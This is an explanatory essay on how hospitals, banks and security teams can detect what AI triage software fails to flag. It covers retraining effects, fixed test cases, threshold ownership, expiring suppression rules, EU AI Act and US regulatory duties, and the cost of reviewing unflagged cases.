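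Retraining can also delay an alarm, because a model that adapts to new conditions leaves less error to detect. After a large simulated change, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations. After a smaller change, the alarm went off in fewer than half the runs, because retraining often corrected the model first. When the researchers tested the method on records of nausea and vomiting after surgery, a model that was never retrained set off the alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a retrained one stayed accurate. The absence of an alarm can therefore be a good sign, but hospitals need to keep the monitoring data separate from the training data for the test to remain independent.

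In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider what such a chart should measure, using a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Average precision and negative predictive value are easy to understand, but they can stay steady while the model gets worse for one group of patients and better for another. Checking chosen groups separately reveals this, but requires more data and more tests. The strictest option sets off an alarm if the model is overconfident about any kind of patient. It can react sooner, but the alarm may come from a very small group, or from one the model was wrong about from the start.

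Any of the three measures can use ordinary records or a randomized trial. In ordinary records, doctors decide who gets an early follow-up appointment, so the hospital has to rely on assumptions like those above. A trial that assigns appointments at random removes the bias that doctors' choices introduce, but it denies some patients an appointment that a doctor would have given them. Withholding care this way could be acceptable for a follow-up visit with uncertain benefits, but not for antibiotics when a patient probably has sepsis.

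### Comparing software with its predecessor

A hospital can also compare a new model with its predecessor. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model silently beside version 2, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They compared the versions only once, but a hospital could do so every few months. If both models become less accurate together, patients or record-keeping have probably changed. If only the new one does, the cause is more likely to be its own settings or training.

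The old model can also reveal specific cases that the new one misses. Suppose each version flags 1,000 cases a month, with 800 in common. Staff can review the 200 that only the old version flagged. If four of these are serious, the new version has missed at least four serious cases. A random sample of 200 unflagged cases would contain fewer than one on average. But this review can't reveal serious cases that neither version flags. The old model's scores may also be affected by the new model's alerts. Version 1 of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so if an alert from version 2 led a doctor to order antibiotics, version 1's score could rise.

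A fixed set of old cases tests whether the software has changed. Suppose an organization keeps 200 serious cases from before launch and runs them through the system every month. If the system flags 180 of them in May and 172 in June, the drop can't be due to chance in which cases were chosen, because the cases are the same. An update, a new threshold or a suppression rule must have changed the results, and staff can examine each case the system no longer flags to find out why. A language-model agent may give different answers to the same case, so staff should run each one several times. The method won't reveal new kinds of serious case, and it stops being useful if developers tune the software on the same 200 cases.

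Outcomes recorded outside the triage process, such as deaths or customer reports of fraud, can reveal kinds of missed cases that a test set doesn't include. But many things besides triage affect these outcomes. A rise in deaths on a ward could result from missed alerts, a staff shortage or a bad flu season.

### Changes in how staff behave

Other signs appear before outcomes do. A falling acknowledgement rate can show that staff are ignoring serious cases the software flagged correctly, which a sample of unflagged cases would miss. Feng and colleagues cite research in which clinicians' use of sepsis alerts from TREWS depended on their earlier experience with the system, so the rate partly reflects what staff have learned from past alerts. The rate can also fall for a good reason, such as staff already treating most of the flagged patients.

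Shorter review times may mean that staff have become more skilled or that they have started to skim. Suppose the median review drops from six minutes to three. If staff still catch as many planted test cases as before, the change is probably harmless. If they catch fewer, the organization is missing serious cases that its staff have opened and dismissed.

Growth in suppression rules, like the build-up of exclusions in SigmaHQ, can reveal a falling standard. The number of rules is only a rough guide, because one broad rule can hide more alerts than fifty narrow ones. Better measures are the number of alerts each rule stops and the number of rules nobody has reviewed in the past year. When exclusions are written into a detection rule, a security team can run the rule without them on a sample of stored logs to estimate how many alerts they stop.

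Watching more signals produces more false alarms. If each chart gives a false alarm once every 18 years, a hospital group with 12 charts at each of 10 hospitals will see one about every two months. The group can raise the thresholds, but that delays every real alarm. It could instead set formal alarms only on the charts of sampled miss counts and use the other signals to investigate a rise in misses. For example, if the fixed test cases give the same results as before, staff can look for changes in the cases the software receives rather than in its settings.

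## Who is responsible for what the system leaves unseen?

A chart showing that misses are rising is of little use unless someone is responsible for acting on it. Often nobody is, because several people influence what the software misses and each sees only part of the result.

| Who | What they decide | What they usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the model works and when it changes | Test results and problems that customers report |
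| Manager | The threshold and the suppression rules | Workload and precision |
| Staff | What to do about a flagged case | The flagged cases |
| Patient, customer or applicant | Whether to complain | The harm, but rarely the software's part in it |

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that US healthcare provider groups are lobbying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to make technology companies answerable for how these tools perform. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. That is reasonable for the model itself, but hospitals that use the same model may need quite different thresholds, as they did with the Epic Sepsis Model. A vendor also can't count the patients a hospital missed unless the hospital supplies their outcomes.

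Blaming staff for what the software misses is often unfair. Jovchevski and colleagues think that someone who trusts the software when it flags nothing, without checking readily accessible evidence, is plausibly negligent, but they exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. In those cases, it makes more sense to hold the manager who set the workload responsible.

### A named owner and a written reason

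An organization can make one person responsible for each threshold, including the serious cases that fall below it. This owner approves changes to the threshold, receives estimates of how many serious cases the system misses, and can lower the threshold. An owner whose performance target covers only workload has a reason to raise it, so the target should include missed cases too.

The owner can't always be on duty, so other people need some authority too. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, who urged hospitals to settle who has authority before they introduce an AI tool. The article distinguishes between the authority to override the tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit and to decide that it is safe to use again. A night nurse may need the power to override the tool,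 while the decision to resume using it can wait for the owner.

Each change to a threshold also needs a written record of the reason, the old setting, the expected loss and the total loss since launch. The manager in the earlier example would have seen from the total how eight small losses were adding up.

Documenting a risk is weak protection on its own. NASA formally waived its launch constraint before each flight, and having to document the waiver did not stop the *Challenger* launch. The history of SigmaHQ's detection rules gives some evidence that records help people discover a problem years later, but less evidence that they prevent one.

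### Suppression rules that expire

If a suppression rule has an expiry date, it ends unless somebody defends it, rather than continuing until somebody objects to it.

Suppose a security team adds ten rules a month. If none expires, it has 360 after three years, and the total keeps growing. If each rule lasts a year and the team renews half of those that expire, the total levels off at 240, with 20 renewal decisions a month. If it renews 90% of them, the total eventually levels off at 1,200, with 100 decisions a month. At that pace, people may well renew rules without reading them.

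Letting an exclusion expire can also trigger many harmless alerts, so the team should first test the rule without the exclusion on stored logs. The SigmaHQ data show how exclusions accumulate without expiry dates, but not how much expiry dates would help.

### Ways to challenge a low ranking

A nurse who is worried about an unflagged patient should be able to call the emergency team without the software's agreement. Patients and relatives may also notice things that are missing from the records. In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis after her hospital did not act on her parents' concerns. England later introduced Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff ask for an urgent review by a different clinical team. Some of these calls have led hospitals to move patients to intensive care, though doctors might have moved some of them anyway.

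Requests for review can be a good place to look for misses. In the running example, suppose people request a review in a quarter of the 20 missed cases and in 1% of the 8,980 harmless unflagged ones. Staff would receive about 95 requests a month, and five of them, or one in 19, would be serious, compared with one in 450 unflagged cases chosen at random.

But like the vulnerability database's email address, this route mostly helps people who already suspect a problem, so it can't replace random review.

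### Regular work without the system

Staff can also work without the software at set times, to keep their skills and form judgements without being influenced by its scores. The evidence on whether this protects skill is mixed. The Japanese and Polish colonoscopy doctors both did some examinations without the software, but unaided detection fell only in Poland.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but the pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing instrument failures. This suggests, by analogy, that a security analyst should practise deciding which alerts matter, not just investigating alerts the software has already selected.

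Practicing on live cases from the unsorted queue takes a lot of staff time because only one in fifty is serious on average, compared with nine in fifty flagged cases. Old cases with known outcomes are safer for practice and give staff immediate feedback, but they won't include new kinds of threat.

### Reviewers who don't benefit from a short queue

A manager with a target for clearing the queue has little reason to look for misses. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies separate safety staff from the managers responsible for release dates, and give the safety staff authority to delay a release. They also want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the usual chain of management. They cite the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a congressional investigation found that managers at the aviation regulator had overruled their own engineers'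 concerns about certification.

Their model for outside review is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. The recommendations are based on case studies, not a comparison of companies with and without such arrangements. East Kent's independent review of stillbirths found weaknesses that a same-day internal review had not, but it examined many more deaths. Independent reviewers also need authority, since TD Bank's own auditors had raised concerns for years.

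### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Many of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists several kinds of triage as high-risk, including software that ranks emergency calls, ranks patients in an emergency department, or flags benefit applications for possible fraud. The Commission includes the benefits software because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal, which can harm the flagged applicants. In an emergency department, however, the patients at greatest risk may be those the software ranks low.

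Other triage falls outside these rules. The list of high-risk uses, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes credit scoring but excludes software that detects financial fraud. A company's filter for security alerts will usually be outside the list too.

The European Commission's oversight rules, in *Article 14*, require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since training in Skitka's study did not reduce omission errors. Providers also don't control how many cases a deployer gives each person, which affects whether that person has time to check them.

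Deployers have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which would help someone who wants to challenge a low ranking.

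Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. An interval cancer or a child-welfare outcome can take two years to appear, so a deployer that kept logs for only six months could not trace such a miss. The rule also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which is a good reason to keep these logs longer.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime after it is sold. None of these three articles expressly requires anyone to examine unflagged cases. A regulator could argue that Article 72 implies it, because a provider can't establish that a triage system is still accurate without some estimate of its misses. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use them to settle the question by asking how providers estimate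 sensitivity, the share of true cases that a system flags.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether a new threshold would count as a significant change.

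Digital Policy Alert lists Article 72 as applying to regulated products since 2 August 2026. But providers must use the monitoring it requires to evaluate compliance with requirements that don't take effect for those products until 2028, so it is unclear how much effect the article has in practice before then.

### Guidance in the United States

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement about models used to combat money laundering.

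The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* supports several of the safeguards above. It recommends that banks identify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life and validate vendors' models even if the code is kept secret. It also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made.

The guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but lets the method depend on the available data. A bank usually doesn't know the outcome of a transaction it never examined, so it could follow the guidance without examining any unflagged transactions.

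The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, generative AI and AI agents, so it could exclude both fixed monitoring rules like TD Bank's and a language-model agent that closes alerts. It leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for excluded tools through its own governance.

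Guidance on medical AI is less settled. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft warns that performance may decline in real use and says manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency intends to finalize the guidance in fiscal year 2027. The draft is nonbinding, so it can't require anyone to examine unflagged patients.

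The FDA is also looking for better ways to measure how devices perform after they go into use. In August 2026 it requested comments on monitoring generative AI devices, and in November Schabacker said the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop an evaluation framework with hospitals. If that framework counts only problems that clinicians report, it will leave out the misses they never notice.

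### Can people oversee cases they never see?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that they ask people to recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Having a human involved then makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift blame onto the person who was supposed to catch the error.

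Green would put the burden on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

People sometimes catch a system's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Without the workers, the process would have lost this protection against wrong scores.

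Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it requires accuracy and monitoring in addition to oversight, and that the people who oversee a system must have real authority. Demanding proof in advance can also do harm, because a hospital that waits for conclusive evidence may delay software that would have saved lives.

These replies work best for cases that people read anyway. The hotline workers could compare the call in front of them with the score. The power in Article 14 to override the system "in any particular situation" is of little use when the software has closed the case automatically. Green's criticism is therefore strongest for unflagged cases. An organization can also practically meet his demand for evidence there, by planting test cases to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Schabacker made a similar point about X-rays, that a hospital can't learn how often a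 clinician catches serious errors just by requiring the clinician to look at each image.

### High-reliability organizations

Some organizations seem to notice small problems unusually well. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits such "high-reliability organizations" share. Their members treat small failures as information about the whole system, distrust simple explanations and let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank.

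A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

A hospital could respond similarly to a missed sepsis case. If the patient's score was low because a blood result arrived late, staff would correct the record and check how many other patients had late results. They would also thank the nurse who reported the delay, even if it turned out to be harmless.

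The main objection is that these organizations were unusual. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that a carrier in peacetime can put safety first because it can postpone operations when conditions are bad. An emergency department can't send its patients elsewhere every time someone has a doubt about the software. The researchers who studied these organizations also chose ones that already had good records, and a good record can be misleading. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a history of close calls in the control of American nuclear weapons, although none had led to an accidental war.

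Hospitals have tried to adopt the approach. A 2019 evidence review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that some hospitals with long-running programs reported fewer serious safety events. But most of the studies compared a hospital with its own past, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Hospitals can probably adopt habits that take a few minutes, such as listening to a worried nurse, more easily than they can investigate every anomaly, which requires spare staff.

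### When is the time worth spending?

Reviewing low-ranked cases leaves less time for high-ranked ones. Suppose staff in the running example can do exactly 1,000 reviews a month and use 100 of them for random unflagged cases instead of the lowest-scoring flagged ones. The 600 lowest-scoring flagged cases contain 40 serious ones, so staff miss about 6.7 serious cases a month among the flagged cases they skip and find about 0.2 among the unflagged ones. Overall, they find about 77 fewer serious cases a year.

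The sample can make up for this only by revealing a problem that the organization can fix. Suppose that once every five years something makes the software miss 60 more serious cases a month, and the organization can correct it as soon as it finds out. Five years of sampling causes the organization to miss about 390 serious cases, so the sample has to reveal the problem about six and a half months sooner than it would otherwise have been found.

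A sample this small might also take most of a year to show the decline clearly, because it would find about three misses a year before the decline and ten a year afterwards. It is worth taking only if the decline would otherwise stay hidden for well over a year. That is more likely with security breaches than with hospital patients, whose later records can reveal many misses with less work.

The loss from sampling unflagged cases is much smaller if staff already review many unpromising cases. Suppose they have time for 2,000 flagged cases a month, and the lowest-scoring 1,000 contain only ten serious ones. If they move 100 of those 1,000 reviews to unflagged cases, they find about 0.9 fewer serious cases a month. The sample makes up for that loss if it reveals the same problem just one month sooner.

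An organization should review some unflagged cases in place of its least promising flagged ones when the cases the system misses tend to stay hidden, those flagged cases yield little, and somebody has the authority to act on the results. If staff can't get through the high-scoring cases, those should come first. The organization can still review a few unflagged cases a month, though a sample that small would provide little evidence.
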